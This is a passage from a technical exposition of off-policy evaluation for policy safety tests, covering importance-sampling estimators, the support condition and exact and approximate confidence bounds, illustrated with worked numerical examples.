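where the sums run over all possible episodes. The old policy's probability cancels, which leaves the new policy's expected return. If we set G(H) = 1 for every episode, the same calculation shows that the weights average to 1.

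The proof also works when the policy has access to only part of the state. Suppose a patient has an unmeasured infection. The probability of the recorded episode is a sum over all the courses the infection could have taken. Each term contains different environment factors but the same action probabilities, because the policy's actions depended only on the observations. We can therefore factor the action probabilities out of the sum, and the remaining sum is again the same for both policies. Thomas proves this generally for environments with hidden states. The policies must use only recorded observations, but those observations need not be enough to predict what happens next.

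### A two-step example

Suppose an episode has two steps. The old policy picks action A or B with probability 0.5 each time, and the new policy picks A with probability 0.9. Harm occurs if and only if the policy picks A twice.

| Actions | Probability under old policy | Probability under new policy | Weight | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0.25 | 0.81 | 3.24 | 1 |
| A, B | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0 |
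| B, A | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0 |
| B, B | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0 |

The four kinds of episode are equally common in the data, so the average weight is (3.24 + 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.04)/4 = 1. The unweighted harm rate is 0.25. With weights, each harmful episode counts as 3.24 harms and the others count as none, so the expected estimate is 0.25 × 3.24 = 0.81, which is the new policy's true harm rate.

Estimating from the old policy's episodes gives a higher variance than running the new policy itself. If we ran the new policy, each episode would give a 0 or a 1, with a variance of 0.81 × 0.19, or about 0.15. The weighted numbers are 0 or 3.24, with a variance of 1.97. An estimate from the old policy's data therefore needs about 13 times as many episodes to be equally precise, and this factor can grow very quickly as episodes get longer. *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal*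 relates the variance to the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' episodes. This measure of their difference equals the mean squared weight minus 1, which is 1.69 here.

Weighting can sometimes reduce the variance. *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier work in which a well-chosen behavior policy gave more precise estimates than the new policy's own episodes. In our example, a behavior policy that picks A with probability 0.95 would reduce the variance to 0.07. But that policy would do harm in 90% of its episodes, and a safety test usually has to use existing data from the old policy.

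### Actions that the old policy never took

The proof divides by Pr(H | β), so it covers only episodes that the old policy could have produced. Importance sampling is unbiased for every possible score only if the old policy has a nonzero probability of taking each action that the new policy might take in the same situation. This is called the support condition. The program won't report an error when the condition fails, because an action with probability zero never appears in the log, so it never divides by zero. The missing episodes contribute nothing to the average.

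Suppose that the old policy in the example always follows A with B. Half of its episodes are then A, B, with a weight of 0.09/0.5 = 0.18. The episodes B, A and B, B each make up a quarter, with weights of 0.36 and 0.04 as before. None of these episodes contains harm, so the estimated harm rate of the new policy is 0, although the true rate is 0.81. More data increase the test's confidence in this wrong estimate. Li, Bi and Ding (2026) call such gaps "audit blind spots" in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* and point out that more episodes from the same old policy cannot fill them.

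If the score is never negative, leaving out episodes can only lower the expected estimate or leave it unchanged, because every missing term in the sum is zero or positive. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses this fact to show that its lower bounds on a policy's return remain valid when the support condition fails. A number that is probably below the mean of the estimates is probably also below the true return, which is at least as large as that mean. An upper bound on harm can become invalid, because leaving out episodes can make the estimate of harm too low and the new policy look safer than it is.

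We can repair this by scoring safety instead of harm. We give each episode 1 if it was safe and 0 if it was harmful, weight these scores, and compute a lower bound on the new policy's rate of safe episodes. Subtracting that bound from 1 gives an upper bound on its harm rate. In the example, all the recorded episodes are safe, so the expected estimate of the safe rate is 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.25 × 0.36 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.19. The implied harm rate is 0.81, which is correct because the missing episodes are harmful. Had they been harmless, the estimate would still have been 0.81, since this method treats every missing episode as harmful. The test may therefore reject a good policy, but it does not become more likely to release a bad one.

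The test has to reverse h, which is 1 for harm and 0 otherwise, before weighting it, so it should average w · (1 − h). Averaging 1 − w · h would give 1 in the example, as though the new policy were perfectly safe. Thomas recommends the same order for a different reason. Reversing the weighted numbers turns their rare, very high values into rare, very low ones, and Thomas's bounds work well only with rare high values.

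The relative constraint in the previous section needs the same care, because its scores are −1 and 0 and a missing harmful episode makes the new policy look better. Adding 1 to every score for both policies before weighting solves the problem without changing the difference between them.

An average weight well below 1 can be a sign that the support condition fails. In the example it is 0.19, because the old policy could have produced only 19% of the new policy's episodes. But the average can also be low by chance when the condition holds, if a few rare episodes carry most of the weight. In one of Thomas's grid experiments, every action had a nonzero probability, so the support condition held. But a single sequence of moves made up half of the new policy's episodes and had a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷ under the old policy. After four million episodes, no estimator had come close to the new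 policy's true performance.

### Estimators with less variance

Many estimators reduce the variance of ordinary importance sampling. The table applies the main ones to the two-step example, using the original old policy, which picks A and B equally often. For comparison, running the new policy itself gives a variance of 0.15.

| Estimator | Bias | Variance per episode | Usable in an exact test |
|---|---|---|---|
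| Ordinary | None | 1.97 | Yes |
| Per-decision | None | 1.97 | Yes |
| Self-normalized | Toward the old policy, shrinking with more data | 0.14 in large samples | No |
| Doubly robust, with a rough model | None | 0.49 | Yes, if the model comes from other data |
| State-frequency ratios | Depends on the estimated ratios | 1.97 with the true ratios | Only if the ratios are known |

**Per-decision importance sampling** gives each reward its own weight. A reward at step 3 cannot depend on the action at step 4, so the ratio for step 4 only adds noise to it. Let w_t be the product of the ratios from step 1 through step t, and let γ be the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards. The estimate from one episode is

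w₁ r₁ + γ w₂ r₂ + γ² w₃ r₃ + … + γ^(T−1) w_T r_T

It is unbiased because the omitted ratios average to 1 whatever happened before them. The table shows no gain because the harm in the example occurs at the last step, where the two methods use the same weight. If the harm occurred as soon as the policy picked A at step 1, the variance would fall from 1.85 to 0.81. Recording harm at the step where it first happens, rather than at the end of the episode, can therefore reduce the variance.

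Exact bounds depend on the lowest and highest values the estimates can take, and negative rewards can make the lowest value extremely low. On Thomas's four-by-four grid, with returns rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the lowest value the per-decision formula could produce was about −10⁵⁸. To fix this, Thomas subtracts the smallest possible reward from every reward before weighting, then adds the corresponding constant back. The estimate stays unbiased, can no longer fall below zero, and regains the protection against missing episodes.

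However, this remedy loses most of the gain in precision. Thomas used 500,000 episodes from a random policy to evaluate a better policy with a true score of 0.900. The estimates from all three methods averaged 0.900. The ordinary estimates from single episodes ranged from about 0 to 68, and roughly 70% were close to zero. The per-decision estimates ranged only from 0.8 to 1.6, but those from the shifted version ranged from 0.01 to 60.

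**Self-normalized importance sampling**, which most papers call weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes m:

( w(H₁) G(H₁) + … + w(H_m) G(H_m) ) / ( w(H₁) + … + w(H_m) )

One huge weight can no longer push the estimate outside the range of the observed returns, because that weight also appears in the denominator. In the example, the variance in large samples is about a fourteenth of the ordinary estimator's.

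However, this estimator is biased. With a single episode, the weight cancels and the estimate is that episode's return, which reflects the old policy. In the example, the estimated harm rate averages 0.25 with one episode, 0.41 with two, 0.74 with ten and just under 0.81 with a hundred. The estimator is consistent, meaning it converges to the true value as data accumulate, but small samples understate the harm when the new policy is more harmful than the old one. This is less dangerous if the test compares the two policies, because bias toward the old policy makes them look alike but does not by itself make the worse one look better. If the test uses an absolute limit, the bias can be enough to pass an unsafe policy.

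An exact test cannot apply the formulas for independent averages to this estimator, because each episode's contribution depends on all the other weights and the mean of the estimate is not the quantity the test has to bound. The estimator also loses the one-sided protection when the support condition fails. In the earlier case where the old policy never picks A twice, every recorded episode is safe, so the estimated safe rate is 0.19/0.19, or 100%, while the true rate is 19%.

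The two ideas can be combined by normalizing the weights separately at each step. Thomas shows that one earlier way of doing this was wrong because, when the two policies are identical and there is no discounting, its estimate converges to the expected return divided by the number of steps. Thomas's corrected version is consistent, and when rewards were spread over long episodes, its mean squared error was about a quarter that of ordinary self-normalization. Thomas chose the corrected version for approximate tests and the shifted per-decision estimator for exact ones.

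**Doubly robust estimators** add a model that predicts returns. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method from one-step decisions to episodes. Let Q̂(o, a) be the model's prediction of the remaining return if the new policy takes over after action a, and let V̂(o) be the average of Q̂ over the new policy's actions. The estimate is V̂(o₁) plus, for every step t,

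γ^(t−1) w_t · [ r_t + γ V̂(o_{t+1}) − Q̂(o_t, a_t) ]

where V̂ is zero after the last step. The bracket is the model's prediction error at that step. Importance weights thus apply only to the errors, which are small if the model is good.

Suppose that a model for the two-step example predicts harm in only half of the episodes in which the policy picks A twice. The model alone would estimate the new policy's harm rate as 0.405. The doubly robust estimate is 0.405 for each of the three harmless kinds of episode and 0.405 + 3.24 × 0.5 = 2.025 for the harmful kind. The average is 0.25 × 2.025 + 0.75 × 0.405 = 0.81. So a model that is off by a factor of two leaves the estimate unbiased and still cuts the variance to a quarter. With a perfect model, every episode would give 0.81.

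The name "doubly robust" refers to a version that estimates both the action probabilities and the model, and is accurate in large samples if either estimate is right. Here the probabilities are known, so the model only affects the variance. The model must be fitted to data other than the episodes being averaged, such as the selection data. An exact test can then apply Hoeffding's inequality, although Jiang and Li say that such strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice. The support condition still matters because the estimate relies on the model's predictions for actions that the old policy never took. If these predictions are too favorable, even a lower bound on reward can fail.

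Jiang and Li also prove that, without assumptions about how past observations determine future ones, no unbiased estimator can have lower variance than a doubly robust estimator with perfect predictions. The remaining variance comes from randomness in the environment.

In an experiment on Mountain Car, a standard control problem, a rule recommended the policy with the highest lower bound. The doubly robust version found larger improvements than importance sampling because it accepted policies that differed more from the old one. When the candidates were deliberately bad, the doubly robust version was about as safe as importance sampling with 5,000 episodes. The rule chose among 40 combinations of data split and policy, and the bounds did not account for this choice. The experiment is therefore evidence that the estimator is precise, but it does not test a guarantee at a fixed δ.

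**Ratios of state frequencies** avoid the long products altogether. Ordinary weights ask how likely the whole sequence of actions was. If the current state s contains everything that matters for the future, it is enough to ask how often each policy reaches that state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the contribution of the reward at step t as

γ^(t−1) · [ d_t(s_t | π) / d_t(s_t | β) ] · [ π(a_t | s_t) / β(a_t | s_t) ] · r_t

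where d_t(s | π) is the probability that policy π is in state s at step t. Imagine a clinic that sees a new patient at each step and chooses A or B with the probabilities from our example. Past choices don't affect who comes next, so the first ratio is always 1 and the weight is either 1.8 or 0.2, with a variance of 0.64. By the tenth step, the product of all the action ratios would have a variance of about 140.

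This saving depends on observing the full state. In the two-step example, the state at step 2 has to include the first action, because that action helps determine whether harm occurs. If the log omits it, both policies seem to reach the same state at step 2, and a harmful episode gets a weight of 1.8 instead of 3.24. The estimated harm rate is then 0.45 rather than 0.81, however many episodes there are. Scoring safe episodes instead gives a safe rate of 0.55, which implies the same wrong harm rate. According to *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026), efficient methods exist for fully observed states, but generic methods without that assumption, including doubly robust ones, generally have a variance that grows exponentially with the horizon.

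The frequencies are also unknown in practice, so the algorithm has to estimate the ratios, and errors in those estimates affect the result. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) combines estimated ratios with a model of returns so that the result is accurate if either one is. This helps, but an exact test would also require bounds on the errors in both.

### Accuracy and valid bounds

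In the largest comparison of these methods, estimators that are hard to use in an exact test performed better. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) tested 33 estimators in eight environments and found no overall winner. The best purely weight-based method, a self-normalized per-decision estimator, came within 10% of the most accurate estimator in only 4.7% of conditions. Fitted Q evaluation, which predicts returns by regression and uses no importance weights, did so in 23.7%.

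A version of MAGIC that used the same regression had the highest figure, 30.0%. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced MAGIC, which blends a model's predictions with a self-normalized doubly robust estimator. *More Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation through Regularized Targeted Learning* (2019) explains that this estimator replaces each doubly robust weight with its share of the total at that step.

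These rankings are based on average error, which matters most to someone who wants a single best guess. But a slightly biased estimator can have a small average error and still produce bounds that fail too often for a safety test. Research has concentrated on best guesses, and *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls high-confidence evaluation "relatively underdeveloped."

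### A complete run on a small grid

The Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial H* runs the whole procedure with ordinary importance sampling on the three-by-three grid from the previous section. The agent starts in the upper left corner and finishes at the goal in the lower right. It receives a reward of +1 for reaching the goal, −1 each time it enters the bottom middle cell, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.9. Under the behavior policy, the agent moves at random, so the support condition holds for any new policy.

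The constraint requires the new policy's expected return to be at least −0.25, with δ = 0.05. The threshold comes from 10,000 additional episodes with the behavior policy, whose average return was about −0.25. The test therefore shows that the new policy meets the threshold, but it shows an improvement over the behavior policy only insofar as the threshold is accurate, because δ doesn't cover error in the threshold.

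The algorithm used the 400 episodes of selection data to search for a candidate policy. The policy has 36 parameters, one for each combination of cell and direction, all starting at zero. After ten steps of gradient descent, most had moved to about 0.2 or −0.2. This changed the action probabilities from 0.25 to values between 0.18 and 0.33, so no single step in an episode could multiply the episode's weight by more than about 1.33. The algorithm then computed the importance-weighted returns of the 600 safety episodes and applied the t bound. The candidate passed, so the algorithm released it. The result is quasi-Seldonian because the test used the t bound.

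The tutorial also repeats the procedure at ten data sizes up to 1,000 episodes, with 20 trials at each size. It runs each released policy for 1,000 new episodes to check its true return. The algorithm sometimes returned No Solution Found when it had little data, but it released a policy in every trial at about 1,000 episodes. None of the released policies violated the constraint.

Twenty trials per size are too few to confirm a failure rate below 5%. An algorithm that failed 10% of the time would have no failures in 20 trials about 12% of the time. The problem is also easy, since a policy that moves at random leaves so much room for improvement that the search probably produced few unsafe candidates for the test to reject. According to the tutorial, the failure rate can exceed δ with about ten episodes or fewer.

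## Confidence intervals for importance-weighted returns

Each episode yields one importance-weighted return. These returns are independent and their mean is the expected return of the policy being evaluated, so Hoeffding's formula applies to them just as it applies to a classifier's errors. The range b is 1 for a classifier's errors, but for weighted returns it can be as large as the largest importance weight, which can grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

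### How the weights grow with the horizon

In the two-step example, the old policy picks actions A and B with probability 0.5 each, and the new policy picks A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. If episodes last ten steps instead, an episode of ten A's has a weight of 1.8¹⁰, or about 357. If each episode gets a score between 0 and 1, the weighted scores range from 0 to 357, and Hoeffding's margin for 4,000 episodes rises from 0.019 to about 6.9, which is useless for an expected score between 0 and 1. The number of episodes needed grows with the square of the range, so recovering the old margin would take about 510 million episodes.

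The variance also grows exponentially, though more slowly than the squared range. At each step, the squared ratio of the action probabilities averages 0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.64, so the mean squared weight after ten steps is 1.64¹⁰, or about 141. Dividing the number of episodes by the mean squared weight gives the effective sample size, a rough measure of how many episodes from the new policy would be equally informative. For the 4,000 episodes, the effective sample size is about 28.

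| Steps | Largest weight | Mean squared weight | Effective size of 4,000 episodes | Episodes for a Hoeffding margin of 0.019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.64 | 2,440 | 13,000 |
| 5 | 18.9 | 11.9 | 337 | 1.4 million |
| 10 | 357 | 141 | 28 | 510 million |
| 20 | 127,000 | 19,800 | 0.2 | 65 trillion |

The effective sample size is so small because a few episodes have most of the total weight. In the ten-step example, about 95% of the old policy's episodes contain seven A's or fewer. Each of these has a weight below 0.5, and together they account for only 7% of the total. The episodes with nine or ten A's, about 43 out of 4,000, account for 74%. Only about four of the 4,000 episodes consist entirely of A's, but they account for 35%. The data have a 2% chance of containing no all-A episodes, in which case the estimate would be about a third too low.

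Thomas shows that, as data accumulate, such an estimate starts near zero, jumps when an episode with a huge weight arrives, and then slowly declines until the next such episode. In the grid experiment described earlier, the sequence of moves that mattered most had a weight of about 7 × 10⁴⁶ and never appeared in the data.

How fast the weights grow depends on how much the policies differ. If the new policy picked A with probability 0.55 instead of 0.9, the largest weight after ten steps would be 2.6 and the mean squared weight 1.1. Hoeffding's formula would then need about 27,000 episodes instead of 510 million. Tests on supervised data don't need more data just because the new model differs more from the old one. Long episodes are also manageable when both policies strongly favor the same actions. Thomas's grid includes a pair of nearly deterministic policies whose episodes usually last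 100 steps. All the estimators worked well when the old policy took the new policy's preferred actions most of the time, but badly when the two policies swapped roles, because each rare departure from the usual action then multiplied the weight by a large factor.

The weighted returns can have a high variance even when the new policy's outcomes vary little. If the new policy in the ten-step example is always safe, its outcomes do not vary at all, but the weighted scores still have a variance of about 140. Chandak, Shankar and Thomas (2021), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation*, estimate the variance of the outcomes themselves for users who want to limit it, for example in medical treatment. They estimate the mean squared return with importance weights and subtract the square of the mean return. To keep the result unbiased, they estimate the mean return separately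 on two halves of the data and multiply the two estimates. The variance of this estimator, like that of the others, grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

### Lower bounds and the range

A safety test that scores safe episodes as 1 and harmful ones as 0 before weighting them needs a lower bound on the mean, which is much easier to obtain from weighted data than an upper bound. *PACK* (2026), a paper on protein design, explains that an event with a very large weight can contribute heavily to the mean yet be so rare that a sample of fixed size will probably miss it. A finite upper bound therefore requires some outside limit on what the sample may have missed, but a lower bound doesn't, because weighted scores are never negative and missed events could only raise the mean.

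Let X₁, …, X_m be the weighted scores of the m safety episodes. Hoeffding's lower bound is their mean minus the same margin as before, b · √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) ).

In the ten-step example, suppose that the new policy is always safe, so its true safe rate is 1, and that each kind of episode appears in the data exactly as often as expected. With 4,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's lower bound on the safe rate is then 1 − 6.9 = −5.9, which is uninformative because a rate can't be below 0.

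**Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein bound**, from 2009, uses the standard deviation s of the observed numbers as well as their range:

mean − s · √( 2 ln(2/δ) / m ) − 7b · ln(2/δ) / ( 3(m − 1) )

The range is now divided by m instead of √m, so its effect shrinks much faster as data accumulate. In the example, the term with s is 0.51 and the term with b is 0.77, which gives a bound of −0.28. With 100,000 episodes, the terms fall to 0.10 and 0.03 and the bound rises to 0.87, while Hoeffding's bound is still negative.

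The empirical Bernstein bound uses one range for all the data, which can be a disadvantage when the episodes come from several behavior policies. Suppose that one of 100 weighted returns could be as high as 100 and the other 99 could not exceed 0.1. The bound's range term alone is then 8.7. Hoeffding's inequality can use a separate range for each return, so its whole margin would be 1.2.

**Anderson's bound**, from 1969, does not use the theoretical range at all. Sort the numbers so that z₁ ≤ z₂ ≤ … ≤ z_m, and let z₀ = 0. With the constant that Massart derived in 1990, the bound is

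z_m − Σ (z_{i+1} − z_i) · min{ 1, i/m + √( ln(2/δ) / (2m) ) }

where the sum runs from i = 0 to m − 1. The square root limits how far the observed share of values below any point is likely to be from the true share. Write ε for this square root. The formula amounts to replacing the largest values, a share ε of the data, with zeros and then taking the average. With 4,000 episodes, ε is 2.1%, so the bound counts the 86 largest weighted scores as zero.

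In the ten-step example, this gives a lower bound of 0.22, which is better than the two previous bounds. But the bound improves slowly as episodes are added. With 100,000 episodes, it still replaces the largest 0.43% of the scores. These scores come from all the episodes with ten A's and about a third of those with nine, so the bound is only 0.52.

Thomas also considers a bound that divides the data into blocks and takes the median of the block means, so that a single extreme value can distort only one block's mean. This method requires the true variance. When the user must bound the variance from the data, the bound again depends on the range, whose effect shrinks only as 1/√m, as in Hoeffding's bound.

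### Cutting off the largest values

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh designed a bound specifically for importance-weighted returns. It replaces every value above a cutoff c with c itself and applies the empirical Bernstein bound to the result. With Y_i = min(X_i, c), the bound is

mean of Y − s_Y · √( 2 ln(2/δ) / m ) − 7c · ln(2/δ) / ( 3(m − 1) )

where s_Y is the standard deviation of the truncated values. The cutoff has taken the place of the range, so the largest possible weight no longer matters.

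The proof relies on the fact that lowering some values can only lower the mean. A lower bound on the mean of Y that holds with 95% confidence is therefore also a lower bound on the mean of X with at least 95% confidence. The same reasoning fails for an upper bound because the mean of Y may be far below the mean of X. The theorem also allows a different cutoff for each episode, which helps when several behavior policies produced the data. The method then divides each truncated value by its own cutoff so that all the values lie between 0 and 1.

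A high cutoff c loosens the bound in the same way a large range does, but a low one removes too much of the mean. In the ten-step example with 4,000 episodes, the best cutoff is about 40. It reduces the mean from 1 to 0.69 and the standard deviation from about 12 to 4, which gives a lower bound of 0.42. With 100,000 episodes, it is best not to cut anything off.

The algorithm must choose both the candidate and the cutoff without looking at the episodes it uses for the bound. Thomas and colleagues therefore set aside one twentieth of the data. For each possible cutoff, they use the mean and variance of this sample to predict the bound on the remaining data, and they choose the cutoff with the highest prediction. In his dissertation, Thomas sets aside one fifth instead, which wastes at most 20% of the data if a smaller sample would have been enough. Both the paper and the dissertation describe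 this way of choosing the cutoff as practical rather than optimal.

Bottou and colleagues had independently developed a similar method in 2013. They used the fifth-largest weight in the data as the cutoff and set larger weights to zero. Thomas points out that their bound is only approximate, because the cutoff depends on the same data as the bound. Setting large weights to zero also discards more information than reducing them to c.

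The truncated bound is exact, but it can be very conservative. In one simulation, Thomas drew samples of 5 to 2,000 numbers from a skewed distribution and computed 95% lower bounds in a million trials. Neither Anderson's bound nor the truncated bound ever exceeded the true mean, although a 95% bound can do so in up to 5% of trials and still be valid.

### Mountain Car and online advertising

Thomas and colleagues compared the four bounds on a simplified version of Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill. Episodes lasted at most 20 steps, and returns were between 0 and 1. The old policy performed poorly, and the new policy was a version of it modified to increase returns. They used 100,000 episodes from the old policy, with a mean weighted return of 0.191. The largest weighted return observed was about 316, but the largest possible was over a billion.

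| Bound | Effect of the range | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated | None, but the cutoff c enters as c/m | 0.154 |
| Anderson | None, but the largest observed values matter | 0.055 |
| Maurer and Pontil | b/m | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | b/√m | −5,831,000 |

The best cutoff was around 100. Anderson's bound counted roughly the largest 430 of the 100,000 values as zero, and its result of 0.055 implies that those values made up more than two-thirds of the total. The other two bounds are uninformative because no return can be negative. The experiment used only 20 steps and two related policies, so range-based bounds can fail even when the case is not extreme.

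The second experiment was about advertising on the website of a Fortune 50 company. Thomas and colleagues, working with Adobe, used a simulator that Adobe had fitted to real visitor data. At each of 20 steps, the policy received 31 numbers describing the visitor and chose between two classes of advertisements. A click gave a reward of 1. The old policy averaged about 0.0765 clicks per episode and the new one about 0.086, an improvement of 12%. The researchers measured both rates by running each policy for a million simulated episodes, but they computed the bounds from only the old policy's data.

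With two million episodes, the truncated bound reached 0.077, just enough to show an improvement with 95% confidence. The website had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so this amount of data was realistic. Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22, even with many more episodes. Thomas and colleagues thought the small guaranteed improvement might not justify the cost of deploying a new policy, so they collected three million more episodes, which raised the bound to 0.0803. They then deployed the new policy in the simulator and added a million episodes generated by that policy. The paper gives the final bound as 0.81, apparently a misprint for 0.081, since 0.81 would be more than nine times the policy's true performance.

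A user can also choose a level of return and calculate how confident the data make us that the new policy reaches it. Thomas and colleagues solve the formula for δ and plot this confidence for every possible level. The plot shows a manager both the risk of a large loss and the chance of an improvement, which a single 95% bound cannot do.

Better estimators can reduce the amount of data needed. In his dissertation's version of the advertising problem, Thomas combined the truncated bound with the shifted per-decision estimator and used only 100,000 episodes. The lower bound on the new policy's click rate was 0.447% per step, above the old policy's observed 0.432%. The new policy's true rate was 0.496%. Its improvement over the old policy was somewhat larger than in the earlier experiment, so the estimator may not be the only reason fewer episodes were needed.

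### Tighter exact bounds from betting

More recent exact bounds need neither a range nor a cutoff to bound a nonnegative mean from below. One family, which Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed for bounded data, uses the mathematics of gambling. To test the claim that the true mean is at most z, imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets a fixed share ν of the current wealth on each episode. Every dollar bet pays back X/z dollars, where X is the episode's weighted return. After m episodes, the gambler's wealth is

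(1 − ν + νX₁/z) · (1 − ν + νX₂/z) · … · (1 − ν + νX_m/z)

If the claim is true, each dollar bet pays back at most a dollar on average, so a gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever having $20. If the gambler reaches $20, the test rejects the claim with 95% confidence. The lower bound is the largest z that the test rejects.

*Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) applies a betting bound to importance-sampling estimates when deciding whether to change a policy. It averages the wealth over several values of ν to avoid guessing the best one, and notes that the bound is often tighter for skewed data. This is because Hoeffding-type bounds multiply the margin by the largest possible weight, whereas betting bounds adapt to the observed variance, as *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of how neural networks work, points out. According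 to *STaR-Bets* (2025), however, earlier betting methods did not give the shortest possible intervals for a fixed number of data points, which is the usual situation in a safety test. It shortens the intervals by adjusting the bets as the data come in.

### A bound based on random averages

Norbert Gaffke's 2005 test for the mean of nonnegative numbers gives a still tighter bound, but Gaffke could not prove that the test was valid. In *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable*, Learned-Miller and Thomas (2019) studied the corresponding confidence interval and found it competitive with Student's t, without assuming normality, but they too could only conjecture that it had the promised coverage. In July 2026, Vlassis and Thomas proved Gaffke's conjecture for every sample size and confidence level in *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random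 Variables*.

The lower bound is easy to compute:

1. Add a single zero to the m weighted returns.
2. Draw m + 1 random shares that add up to 1, with every possible division equally likely.
3. Use these shares to take a weighted average of the m + 1 numbers.
4. Repeat the last two steps many times. The 5th percentile of the averages is the 95% lower bound.

With only one episode, the share of its return is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so the lower bound is 5% of the return, the same bound that Markov's inequality gives. With more episodes, the random averages cluster around the sample mean, and the added zero matters less. A computer can also calculate the percentile without random draws. *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) describes a shortcut for data with few possible values, which is to add up the shares of all the data points with the same value. The ten-step example, where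 every episode is safe, has only eleven possible values.

Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026), in *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means*, showed that in large samples the bound approaches

mean − 1.645 · s / √m

for δ = 0.05. This is the same width as a normal approximation gives, but the guarantee is exact at every sample size. In their simulations with bounded data, Gaffke's interval was shorter than every alternative they tried. They also proved that its lower bound is never below the betting bound with the best fixed ν, whatever the data.

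The table shows the bounds for the ten-step example. The policy is again always safe, so its true value is 1, and each kind of episode again appears in the data as often as expected.

| 95% lower bound | 4,000 episodes | 100,000 episodes | 1 million episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5.9 | −0.38 | 0.56 |
| Maurer and Pontil | −0.28 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Anderson | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Truncated, with the best cutoff | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
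| Gaffke | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Achieving the original margin of 0.019 would take about 510 million episodes with Hoeffding's bound, 3.1 million with Maurer and Pontil's, and one million with Gaffke's. The truncated bound needs slightly more episodes than Maurer and Pontil's here because the cutoff no longer helps and choosing it uses some of the data. Bounds like Maurer and Pontil's still need the cutoff in problems like Mountain Car, where the largest possible weight is millions of times the largest observed one. Gaffke's bound avoids this problem and doesn't require setting data aside.

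Gaffke's bound also improves exact tests of classifiers. For yes-or-no data, it equals a bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. For the earlier classifier, with harmful errors on 3% of 1,000 safety points, the upper bound is about 4.0%, compared with 6.9% for Hoeffding and 3.9% for the t bound, so the classifier passes an exact test at the 5% limit. With 50 points and no errors, where the t test wrongly approved too many models, the exact upper bound is 5.8%, so the model fails. Much of the extra data that exact tests seemed to need was therefore needed only because they used Hoeffding's formula.

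The weights themselves increase the amount of data needed. With unweighted yes-or-no data, a margin of 0.019 requires about 1,800 data points even in the most variable case. The ten-step example requires one million episodes because of the variance of the weighted scores, which a better formula for the confidence bound cannot remove. The user has to find an estimator with less variance or choose a new policy closer to the old one.

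### Limits of the new bounds

Small samples of very skewed data remain difficult. Ming and colleagues tested whether Gaffke's method could detect that a true mean was 20% above a threshold, using 30 data points and δ = 0.05. It succeeded 45% of the time for a mildly skewed distribution and 6% of the time for one with a very heavy tail. They also found rules that improve slightly on Gaffke's, but by too little to matter in typical applications. *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* (2026) proves that no valid bound that ranks data sets in the same order as Gaffke's can give a higher value.

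The same paper notes that when the data points have different means, Gaffke's lower bound applies to the largest mean rather than the average. This is harmless for nonnegative weighted returns from several fixed behavior policies, because none of their means can exceed the new policy's true expected return. The means equal that return for policies that meet the support condition and are too low for those that don't.

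For data with no upper limit, a two-sided interval still needs outside information. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence* (2025) says that exact methods for such data require a known limit on how heavy the tails are. The intervals in *Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means* (Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada, 2026) require only a limit on some moment higher than the second, such as the mean cubed distance from the mean, yet they approach the width of the normal approximation as data accumulate. Such a limit can be calculated from the action probabilities. In the ten-step example, the mean cubed weight is 2.92¹⁰, or about 45,000.

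*Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data* (2026) shows that heavy tails can force longer intervals when the variance is unknown. If moderate observations reveal only a fraction α of the variance, the shortest achievable interval is about 1/√α times as long, or roughly ten times as long when α = 0.01.

Gaffke's bound also requires independent episodes, so its proof does not cover cases where the operator changes the behavior policy in response to earlier results. Betting bounds and the intervals of Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada remain valid in these cases. Betting bounds can also remain valid when the operator checks the results after every episode and stops once the evidence is strong enough, while the proof of Gaffke's bound assumes a fixed number of episodes.

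## Approximate intervals and intervals built on a model

Even the tightest exact bound needs about a million episodes to reach a margin of 0.019 in the ten-step example. An organization with a few thousand episodes can accept a bound whose error probability is only roughly δ, or it can assume more about the environment and learn a model of it. Approximate bounds have less of an advantage than they used to, because the best exact lower bounds are now almost as tight. A model can reduce the number of episodes needed by much more, but if it has the wrong form, more data will not remove the resulting error.

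### Student's t on weighted returns

The t bound works on importance-weighted returns as it does on a classifier's errors, as long as their mean is nearly normally distributed. The number of episodes needed for this depends on the skewness of the weighted returns, a measure of how lopsided their distribution is. The mean of m returns has the skewness of a single return divided by √m.

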